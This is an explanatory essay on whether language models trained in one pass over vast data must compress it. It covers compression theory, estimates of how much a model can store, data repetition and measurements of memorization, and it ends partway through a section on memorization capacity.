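# Do Language Models Trained Once on Vast Data Have to Compress It?

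## The argument that one-pass training forces compression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. What it learns is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Engineers train many smaller networks for dozens or thousands of epochs, which are full passes over the dataset. Language models mostly get one-pass training, in which each document appears about once in a very large collection of web pages, books and code.

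Many researchers think this regime forces a model to compress its training text, and some add that it forces the model to learn general algorithms. People seldom write the argument out in full, but it has four steps:

1. The corpus holds more information than the weights can.
2. Storing a document seen once does not lower later loss unless its content recurs.
3. So the weights go to what recurs.
4. The cheapest way to hold what recurs is a shared algorithm.

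If all four steps hold, a shortage of storage leads the model to generalize, meaning that it predicts well on data it has not seen. If only the first three hold, the model could store common material very densely, with a separate entry for each item. Step 4 adds the shared mechanism, which is one piece of computation that the model uses for many different inputs.

### Who has made the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, argues that language models must compress because they have to hold thousands of times more knowledge than a person in far fewer connections. In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a model has a trillion connections and a human brain has 100 trillion. He said that compressing requires seeing analogies, and gave the example of asking GPT-4, when it had no web access, why a compost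 heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that both are chain reactions, at very different scales of time and energy. Hinton explained that storing the idea of a chain reaction once, along with how the instances differ, takes less room than storing each instance separately. He told the same story on a podcast by the company Sana, in the episode *Geoffrey Hinton*, where he said that large models look for common structure because encoding with it is more efficient.

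The compost heap example illustrates step 4 but does not confirm it. GPT-4 could produce the analogy on request, but a good answer does not show whether the model uses one stored idea of a chain reaction for both cases. Hinton says he believes it does because the model has a shortage of connections, but that repeats the argument the example is meant to illustrate.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from another direction in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He wanted a reason why training on unlabelled data should help with any other task, and as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported, his answer was compression. A transcript on the forum LessWrong, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, has the central thought experiment. Take two datasets X and Y and a very good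 compressor C, and compress them joined together. The result should be no longer than the two compressed separately:

$$|C(X,Y)| \le |C(X)| + |C(Y)|$$

Any saving comes from structure that X and Y share, and a better compressor finds more of it. The ideal compressor would output the shortest program that prints the data. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Sutskever suggested that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is a rough search over the programs a network can implement, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

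Hinton and Sutskever are often quoted for the same claim, but they give different reasons for it. Hinton argues that a model generalizes because it has few weights for what it must know, which puts it under pressure to compress. Sutskever argues that more weights make a model better able to compress, so his argument doesn't depend on a shortage. He also granted that GPT models can be explained without mentioning compression, as simply learning which text tends to follow which, and he turned to images for separate support. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments on predicting the next pixel, the models that predicted pixels better also had internal activations from which a simple classifier could better identify the picture's category.

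*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the version closest to the four steps. Its introduction compares a model's 8 billion weights with its 15 trillion training tokens. Morris and colleagues later suggest, as "one theory", that a model that can no longer memorize its examples individually has to share information between them to save capacity, and that this sharing leads to generalization. Capacity here means the most information a model can be trained to store.

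### Why a predictor is a compressor

Information theory measures surprise in bits. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability one half costs 1 bit, a token with probability 1/1,024 costs 10 bits, and a token with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15. (Training software usually reports natural logarithms, which differ by a constant factor.) The loss on a whole text is the sum:

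$$-\log_2 p(x_1) \;-\; \log_2 p(x_2 \mid x_1) \;-\; \log_2 p(x_3 \mid x_1 x_2) \;-\; \cdots$$

This sum is also a code length, the number of bits needed to write the text down so that someone can recover it exactly. Arithmetic coding achieves this length. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred, and divides that part in the same way for the next symbol. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the string "AIXI". The letter A has probability 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I then has probability 0.6, which narrows the interval to 0.09 to 0.36, and the whole word ends up as seven binary digits. The final interval is as wide as the product of all the probabilities. Naming a number inside it takes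 about −log₂ of that width in bits, and rounding adds a bit or two for the entire message. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text.

A better predictor is a better compressor, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions. A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it encodes a string in ℓ bits, one can treat 2 to the power −ℓ as the string's probability. Delétang and colleagues used the ordinary file compressor gzip in this way to generate text, images and sound.

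This equivalence is a theorem about any predictor, even one that has memorized a text word for word. It concerns how short the text becomes for someone who already has the model, whereas the four steps concern how the text's information fits into the weights. Many loose claims that language models are compressors switch from the first sense to the second.

### Paying for the model

To bring the weights into the account, one can count them as part of the message. A two-part code sends the model first and then the data as encoded with the model's help:

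$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded using it. Storing the whole training set verbatim in the model reduces the second length to zero but adds as much to the first, so the total doesn't shrink. Short models that fit a lot of data also tend to generalize. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) treat this as a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a short hypothesis that fits many labelled examples is unlikely to do badly on new ones.

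Delétang and colleagues measured both totals on three one-gigabyte files: the start of an English Wikipedia dump, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The language models compressed the files in chunks of 2,048 bytes, while gzip and LZMA2, the method in the 7zip program, compressed each file whole. The figures below give compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the adjusted figure includes 2 bytes for each model weight.

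| Compressor | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, counting the weights | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

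Llama 2 shrinks the Wikipedia file to less than a tenth of its size, but the receiver first needs 14 gigabytes of weights. If the 8.9% rate held on more text of the same kind, Llama 2 would overtake LZMA2 only after about 100 gigabytes, and Chinchilla only after about 950. For any given amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which additional weights cost more than they save. Ordinary compressors do little for the weights themselves: gzip took a 38-million-weight transformer down to only 92.2% of its size. (A much tighter code for weights exists, which works by replaying the training.)

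The small transformer shows that a model can compress one kind of data well without any general skill. It beat gzip and LZMA2 on Wikipedia even when the size of its weights was counted, but it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. Llama 2 and Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed image patches better than PNG, an image format that reduced them to 58.5% of their original size. Delétang and colleagues credit the large models' ability to pick up a pattern within the chunk they are compressing. That ability does seem to have many uses. But the large models differ from the small one in both size and variety of training data, so the comparison cannot show that a lack of capacity produced the ability.

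There is a second way to pay for a model, and it fits one-pass training almost exactly. In a prequential code, sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained network, both of them train on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated network, and so on:

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D) = \sum_{i} -\log_2 p_{\theta(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}(x_i)$$

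Here θ(x₁,…,xᵢ₋₁) stands for the weights after training on the earlier items. The sender transmits only the training program, which is tiny, so the receiver must redo the entire training run to obtain the weights. One-pass training computes the loss on each batch of text before updating on it, so the sum of the training losses is approximately the prequential code length of the corpus. From the second epoch on, the training loss no longer measures a code length, because the network has already trained on the text it is predicting.

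In these terms, step 2 is that training on a document can shorten the code only for later text, so remembering the document's particular wording saves bits only if some of that wording appears again.

Step 3 follows less directly. An update on a page raises the probability of that page, including its telephone numbers, whether or not they ever appear again. For the weights to end up holding what recurs, later updates have to gradually erase what does not recur and reinforce what does. That is plausible because many updates change the same weights, but it is a claim about how training behaves, and the code lengths alone do not establish it.

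Designers fix the number of weights in advance, and the training loss does not penalize a model for using all of them. Delétang and colleagues call the usual training objective a maximum-compression objective. This is right for the second term of a two-part code, the length of the data given the model, but leaves out the first, the length of the model itself. Compression pressure, meaning anything in training that favours a model which stores less per example, has to come from the fixed number of weights, from each document appearing only once, or from some tendency of gradient descent itself.

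### The budget for one model

Morris and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3 8B as their example. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. They trained much smaller models, based on OpenAI's GPT-2 design, on random strings and estimated that these could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. They did not measure the capacity of Llama 3 8B, but if the estimate carries over, it can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio engineers usually treat as the best use of a fixed computing budget, the capacity would be 0.18 bits per token.

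Morris and colleagues give the corpus size as about 7 terabytes on disk, which looks too low. The corpus has 15 trillion tokens, so that would be less than half a byte per token. Delétang and colleagues estimate 2 or 3 bytes per token, which would make the corpus 30 to 45 terabytes.

Raw size overstates the information, however, because text is predictable. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. If that rate held for the whole corpus, a model that already predicts text well would need 1.4 to 2.1 bits for each token, or 2.7 to 4 terabytes in all. That is 700 to 1,100 times what the weights can hold. The rate is only a rough guide, since Wikipedia markup is more regular than most web text, and duplicate pages would lower the total, but neither correction comes close to a factor of 700. Even if all 16 bits of each weight stored text, the weights would fall short by a factor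 of more than 150.

So step 1 holds for a model like this one. At 20 tokens per parameter the shortfall drops to roughly a factor of ten, and at about 2 tokens per parameter it disappears, so the step could fail for a model with many parameters relative to its data.

A model that cannot store all of its training data can still store a great deal of it. By the same arithmetic, 3.6 gigabytes has room for 13 to 20 billion tokens word for word, or well over 100,000 books, if the model used its weights for nothing else. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, argued in a July 2024 post, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog, that today's models are so large because they are trained to memorize the internet, and that to a remarkable degree they do. He said they can recite the SHA hashes (long, random-looking check codes) of common numbers, and that a single update is sometimes enough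 to fix a detail for a long time. The hashes are consistent with step 3 because they appear on many pages, but detail retained from a single update is harder to reconcile with it.

Storing a document verbatim in the weights can shorten the two-part code if the document recurs. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens takes 2 bits per token to encode, or 2,000 bits. Storing it in the weights takes about 2,000 bits and saves 2,000 if the document appears once, so nothing is gained. If it appears ten times, like a software licence, storing it saves 20,000 bits for the same 2,000. Grammar and arithmetic recur as well as boilerplate, but boilerplate has no underlying algorithm to find.

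### When a rule beats a table

Step 4 is a claim about storage. Suppose a model could handle a family of cases with a table that takes 10 bits per case, or with a general rule that takes 400 bits however many cases there are. The table takes less space until there are 40 cases, when the two are equal. At 1,000 cases, the table takes 10,000 bits and the rule still takes 400. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rule takes up about 111 weights and each table entry about 3. If a family has few members in the training data, the rule saves no space, so there is no reason to prefer it, however elegant.

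A real model can also use a heuristic, a simple rule that is right on a limited range of inputs, and store the exceptions separately. Suppose the heuristic takes 60 bits and gets four cases in five right, and each exception takes 15 bits because the model must store which case it is as well as the answer. Describing n cases then takes 60 + 3n bits. This is shorter than the table from 9 cases on and shorter than the full rule up to 113, so between those numbers a network that compressed perfectly would learn the heuristic and its exceptions. The figures are invented, but the order in which the options win is not specific to them, because a general rule that takes many bits to store shortens the description only when it covers many cases.

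*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares two ways of compressing Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations. Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws. An ingenious stenographer could also have shortened them by abbreviating recurring terms, but only Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be next year. The paper quotes Sutskever saying of well-compressed data that "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". This is true at the limit, where the compressor finds the shortest possible description. Short of that limit, a compressor can save many bits with shorthand, and the bit count alone does not distinguish shorthand from laws like Kepler's.

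Training can't always find a short description, even when one exists. Goldberg and colleagues distinguish the existence of a short program from the difficulty of finding it, which can be extreme. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient learner succeeds on all data that an efficient program can generate. For example, a very short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom generator, but any practical learner would find that output indistinguishable from noise. Text is much easier to learn, and the success of language models shows that training can find much of its structure. Still, even if a shared algorithm is the most compact option, gradient descent will favor it only if a path of small improvements leads to it.

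Most of the doubt therefore falls on the last step, and the evidence is spread over all four:

| Evidence | Step it tests |
|---|---|
| Networks that fit random labels over many epochs | 1 and 2, by removing both conditions: there is room for the data, and the data come back |
| Transformers trained on random strings | 1: how many bits a weight can store |
| Modular division in networks with too little room | 4: whether a shortage of capacity is enough to bring generalization |
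| Compressing a language model by replaying its training | 1: how much information the trained weights really contain |
| Networks trained under an explicit price or limit on their size | 4: whether a direct charge for size leads to shared mechanisms |
| Small language models with far more tokens per parameter than usual | 3: what the weights keep as the budget per token shrinks |
| Rare facts and the parameters they need | 2 and 3: how often something must recur before a model holds it |
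| Small networks that store more features than they have neurons | 4: denser storage as the alternative to a shared algorithm |
| Family trees, two-step facts and arithmetic | 4: whether one mechanism really serves many cases |
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token | 1 and 3: what a model does with extra room |

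## What changes when a network sees its data many times

Step 2 covers documents that a model trains on only once. When a network trains for dozens of epochs, storing an example lowers its loss each time that example returns. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured how much a network can store under those conditions in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*.

### Labels with nothing to learn

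Zhang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by one drawn at random. The random labels stayed fixed from epoch to epoch, so a network could memorize them, but learning them could not help it classify new pictures. Two of the networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters all over a picture, and two were fully connected. The figures below give the percentage of pictures each network got wrong when trained without any of the usual safeguards against memorization. Random guessing would get 90% wrong.

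| Network | Weights | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.2 | 90.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 89.5 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 89.4 |

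The same thing happened on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% accuracy on random training labels and 0.11% on test pictures. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did little to prevent this, and the network still fitted 91% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the same network learned the pattern in the true labels and memorized the false ones.

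The small Inception network had plenty of room to store the labels. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels hold about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any values to n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 pictures, that is about 102,000 weights.

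The small Inception network could therefore have memorized the true labels too, yet it classified 86% of new pictures correctly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalizes well without having a simple class of models to choose from. So a network can generalize without a shortage of storage. This does not refute the four steps, which claim only that a shortage is enough, but it weakens the support for them. Because networks with room to spare also generalize, the fact that language models generalize is not evidence that a shortage made them do so.

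### Reused pictures and fresh pictures

*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) tested how much reuse matters by training one copy of a network on 50,000 pictures for 100 epochs and another on 5 million different pictures in a single pass. Both took the same number of steps with the same settings. CIFAR-10 is too small for the one-pass run, so they used a generative model to produce 6 million similar pictures and an accurate classifier to label them.

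They compared the copies by soft-error, which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label, averaged over test pictures. The copies' soft-errors stayed close for the standard architectures they tried, and were often within 3% of each other across 500 randomly generated ones. The comparison stops once the copy trained on reused pictures gets 99% of its training set right, because after that it barely changes while the other copy keeps improving. The gap was larger with small training sets, and without the random cropping and flipping that make each reuse of a picture slightly different.

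Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a network generalizes well from reused data if it learns quickly from fresh data. In one comparison, a convolutional network with 6.6 million weights and a fully connected one with 1.2 billion both fitted their 50,000 training pictures almost perfectly. The convolutional network did much better on new pictures, and it also learned faster when every picture was fresh. This explanation does not involve a shortage of weights, and even the smaller network had far more than it needed to store the labels.

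The two copies differ sharply in test loss, however, and the compression argument is about loss. As the copy trained on reused pictures keeps fitting them, its weights grow and its probabilities move towards 0 and 1. It picks the right label about as often as the other copy, but when it is wrong, it may have given the right label a probability of one in a thousand, and encoding that label then takes about 10 bits. Measured by code length, it is clearly worse at compressing new pictures.

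### Why storing an example does not pay in one pass

In one-pass training, the model has had no chance to store a batch before the program computes the loss on it, so on average the training loss equals the loss on unseen text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t)\right] = L(\theta_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the text at step t, θ_{t−1} denotes the weights before that step, and L is the average loss over the distribution of text from which the corpus is drawn. When training repeats the data, it instead lowers the average loss over a fixed list of examples, which a model can do by storing the list.

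Suppose a page contains a random ten-digit number, which takes 33 bits to encode. Over 100 epochs, a model that stores the number in the first epoch can save 33 bits in each of the other 99, or about 3,300 bits in total. In a single epoch, it saves nothing unless the number appears on another page. If the number appears on 100 pages, the model can save the same 3,300 bits in one epoch. For any particular string, extra copies in the corpus have the same effect as extra epochs.

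If Zhang and colleagues had trained their networks on new pictures with random labels at every step, the average loss could not have fallen below 3.3 bits per picture, however many weights the networks had. They reused the same pictures, and even then the networks began to fit the random labels only after several epochs.

### What a repeated token is worth

Text for training is growing more slowly than the computing power to train on it, so developers of language models increasingly repeat their data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights to measure the cost. A model of 8.7 billion weights that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. They summarized their runs by converting repeated data into an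 equivalent amount of fresh data:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right)$$

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* estimates that training for R epochs on U unique tokens is worth as much as training once on U + R\*·U·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*)) unique tokens, where R\* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 times U instead of 4 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than about 16 times U.

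Repeating data can make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained a model of 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, and its loss on new text fell for a while, then rose as the epochs continued. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same thing and left most such runs out of their fit. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues from an analysis of linear regression, with some checks on language models, that the number of harmless epochs depends on the size and distribution of the data, so there is no universal limit of four.

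The most detailed measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, who gave each repeated run two comparisons: one epoch on the same text, and the same number of training tokens with all of them fresh. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Later epochs were worth less, and the loss of value was quickest in models with few training tokens per parameter. In models of 23 to 361 million weights, the extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, followed a single quantity z:

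$$\Delta L \approx 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{R-1}{U/N}$$

N is the number of parameters, so z is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Repetition therefore hurts most when the model has room to store its data, which is where step 1 fails. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after fewer than 4. The smaller model had about eight tokens per parameter and could not have stored them all. The larger had half a token per parameter, and at 3.6 bits per parameter (the estimate from random strings) it had room for the whole set. When they increased the text along with the model, keeping 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near four at every size.

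A few epochs matter much less for a model trained on far more data than it can hold. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula predicts that a second epoch would add less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per byte. Chai and Xiong fitted the formula to at most 300 training tokens per parameter, so it may not hold that far out. It still suggests that the ratio of unique data to weights matters more than whether the model sees the data once or twice.

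The effect of repetition depends on the type of text as well as the number of tokens and epochs. After 16 epochs on computer code, a model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it had not risen. This may be because code has lower entropy, meaning it is more predictable, so a model can store a longer stretch of it in the same number of bits, though Chai and Xiong did not test this explanation. The order of repetition also matters. Training on the same portion of data several times in a row raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on seen and unseen text, so a small gap does not prove that a model generalizes well.

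Developers can limit the damage by making memorization harder. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, but with it, loss on new text kept falling as they enlarged the model to 1.4 billion weights, or seven for every token of data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimate that strong weight decay removes about 70% of the overfitting penalty from repetition. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that adding a prediction task with random parts of the input hidden helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. These methods supply some of the pressure against memorization that one-pass training on a large corpus provides on its own. However, weight decay limits the size of the weights, which is only loosely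 related to how many bits they store.

### Memorization at the point of best learning

Average loss can hide what happens to individual strings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, use a strict test for whether a model has memorized a string s. They find the lowest loss on s at any epoch in a model that never trains on it, which is the best prediction the rest of the language makes possible. The model has memorized s once its loss falls below that value, and the score is the fraction by which it does so:

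$$\text{mem}(s) = \frac{\ell_{\text{without } s} - \ell_{\text{with } s}}{\ell_{\text{without } s}}$$

The test does not count a string as memorized if the grammar already makes it predictable, so it measures only what a model has stored about an example beyond the general pattern. Ghosh and colleagues applied it to open models of 0.5 to 13 billion weights, trained for many epochs mostly on artificial languages with known grammars. The models memorized different strings at different epochs. By the epoch with the lowest loss on new strings, they had already memorized some strings, and often many. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot learn a language optimally without memorizing some of its training strings.

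In the example described in detail, the rarest string crossed the threshold first. The common strings shared more of their grammar rules with the others, so a model could predict them well without having trained on them. Here shared rules reduce the need to store individual examples, in line with step 4, but do not remove it. The experiments used many epochs, so they are most relevant to text that recurs in the corpus.

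### Text that recurs within one pass

Much text recurs in web corpora even after developers remove exact and near copies before training. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages with the same content survive the filters. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) adds that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. In a sufficiently capable model, two pages with the same content in different words produce the same gradients, and so the same changes to the weights. A model can therefore see the same fact a thousand times in one epoch, even if no two of the thousand pages containing it share a sentence.

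Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how much exact copies in the training data harm a model. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on a fixed number of tokens, 10% of which came from a pool of repeated documents. Repeating a large pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times did little damage, and the damage was greatest in between. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. That run used 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss matched that of a run without repetition that used only 67% as much computation.

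Throwing the repeated tokens away would have wasted only about 10%, so training on the copies made the model worse. Lack of storage does not seem to be the reason, because even at 16 bits per token, the pool would fill only about 6% of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per weight. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the repeated documents and predicting everything else, and they reproduced the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated samples. The size of the damage is less certain than the peak, because they converted loss into computation with a curve fitted to six runs.

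### Planted texts in the Hubble models

Step 3 also requires later updates to erase whatever the network does not see again. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested this in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. They planted book passages, invented biographies and test questions in the corpus, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

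The models memorized a text in proportion to how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A text with sixteen copies appears about once every 6 billion tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, and about once every 31 billion in a corpus of 500 billion. On nearly all tasks, the 8-billion-weight model remembered text with the same number of copies less well in the larger corpus. It also remembered more than the 1-billion-weight model at any given number of copies.

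Passages that appeared only once in the training data left very little trace. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's loss on a passage can be used to tell that the passage was in its training data. The score below is the probability that the model has a lower loss on a planted passage from a little-read book than on one they left out, so 0.5 is chance. It is for the model with 8 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens.

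| Copies in the corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 |

These results support step 2, and Karpathy's remark that one update can store a detail for a long time now seems to describe the exception. A single copy did measurably improve the answers to some of the planted test questions. Limited capacity alone cannot explain why single copies left only a weak trace, because all the planted text, copies included, came to only 80 million tokens. At 16 bits per token, that is less than 5% of what the larger model could hold. The model did not retain the single copies because the rest of the corpus kept changing the same weights.

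The timing of the copies provides more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-weight models with the planted texts confined to one part of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the model remembered them at first but had forgotten them by the end of training. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than when the copies were spread throughout. So later training does erase what stops recurring, as step 3 requires. But a model also retains some recent text that more training would have erased, so its final weights don't hold only what recurs.

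The models often learned narrowly from repeated data. They remembered the content of biographies that Wei and colleagues planted in several paraphrases, so recurring facts need not be tied to one wording. But memorizing test questions did not make the models better at the task. In WinoGrande, a test in which questions come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers, training on one question of a pair left the models worse at the other than at questions they had not seen. The storage argument predicts this, since a question that appears 256 times is still only one case.

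## Random strings: how many bits a transformer can store

Step 1 needs an estimate of how much the weights can store. Morris and colleagues arrived at the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by training small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on random strings until the models could store no more.

### Separating memorization from generalization

Morris and colleagues first had to separate two kinds of information in a model. They call information about the process that generates its data, such as English grammar, generalization, and information about particular texts unintended memorization. In the formula below, X is the training set, Θ is the process that generates the data, and Θ̂ is the trained model. H(X | Θ) is the number of bits needed to describe X to someone who already has Θ.

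$$\underbrace{H(X)-H(X\mid\hat\Theta)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{H(X\mid\Theta)-H(X\mid\Theta,\hat\Theta)}_{\text{unintended memorization}} \;+\; \text{generalization}$$

Unintended memorization is the number of bits the trained model saves when encoding the training data for someone who already knows the process that generated it. Generalization is the rest of the total.

To estimate this for a single text x, one needs a reference model that stands in for the generating process. Code lengths then replace the entropies:

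$$M_U(x) \approx -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) \;-\; \min\{-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x),\; -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta}(x)\}$$

If a sentence takes 100 bits under the reference model and 70 under the trained model, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the sentence better, the estimate is zero.

### Filling a model with random strings

Nobody knows the exact process that generates English text, but the process for random strings can be specified exactly. Morris and colleagues drew every token uniformly and independently, so no model can predict a new string better than chance. A model that beats chance on its training strings must therefore have stored information about them. For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. If the trained model's total loss on that string is 104 bits, the model has stored the other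 600.

For N strings of S tokens each, from a vocabulary of V tokens, the stored total is

$$M = N S \log_2 V \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta}(x_i)$$

While the dataset is small, the model stores every string and M grows in proportion to N. Once the dataset passes a certain size, M levels off, because the model must divide a fixed number of bits among more strings. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 million parameters can store about 5,100 of these 704-bit strings completely. If it trains on 20,000, it can store only 180 bits of each on average. Morris and colleagues repeated this with models of several sizes. The plateau rose in proportion to the number of parameters, and the slope gives the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.

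The models stored each weight in bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number, and had a mean capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter. Training in float32, which uses 32 bits, raised this to 3.83. Both formats cover the same range of sizes, so nearly all the extra bits in float32 go to finer digits. Capacity would have roughly doubled if training could use those digits for storage, but it rose by 9%. Training therefore seems to store little retrievable information in them, probably because such small changes to a weight barely affect the output. Even in bfloat16, the stored strings account for only 22% of the bits in the weights.

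### Why theorems allow far fewer weights

Mathematicians have proved much higher capacities. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) showed in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer with about √N weights can give any chosen labels to N input sequences, as long as the tokens in them are different enough from one another. In their construction, a small network turns each token into a number, and one attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens) averages these numbers into an identifier for the sequence. A very deep stack of narrow layers then turns the identifier into the label. They also proved that no transformer can do this with substantially fewer weights.

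For a million yes-or-no labels, √N is 1,000 weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction stores about 1,000 bits in each weight by giving it about 1,000 bits of precision. A million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a network with 16-bit weights needs at least 62,500 weights to store them, and this minimum grows in proportion to N. The theorem is therefore compatible with a fixed capacity per weight at a given precision. It also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

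Other bounds depend on what the model has to reproduce. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, study how many contexts a model can fit when the next token can have any probability distribution in each one. Each distribution has about as many free numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, so the answer is on the order of the number of weights divided by the vocabulary size. For 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 80,000 contexts. Real text is much less demanding, because similar contexts have similar continuations. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that memorizing some sets of N sentences takes on the order of N parameters, even if the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

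### An experiment that seems to break the linear rule

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenged the proportional relationship directly. They generated random facts of the form (subject, relation, object), like "Paris, capital of, France", and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them. A transformer's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

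$$d_{\min} = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

Basareh and colleagues conclude that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width. They suggest that earlier studies found a linear relationship because those studies tuned and trained their models too little.

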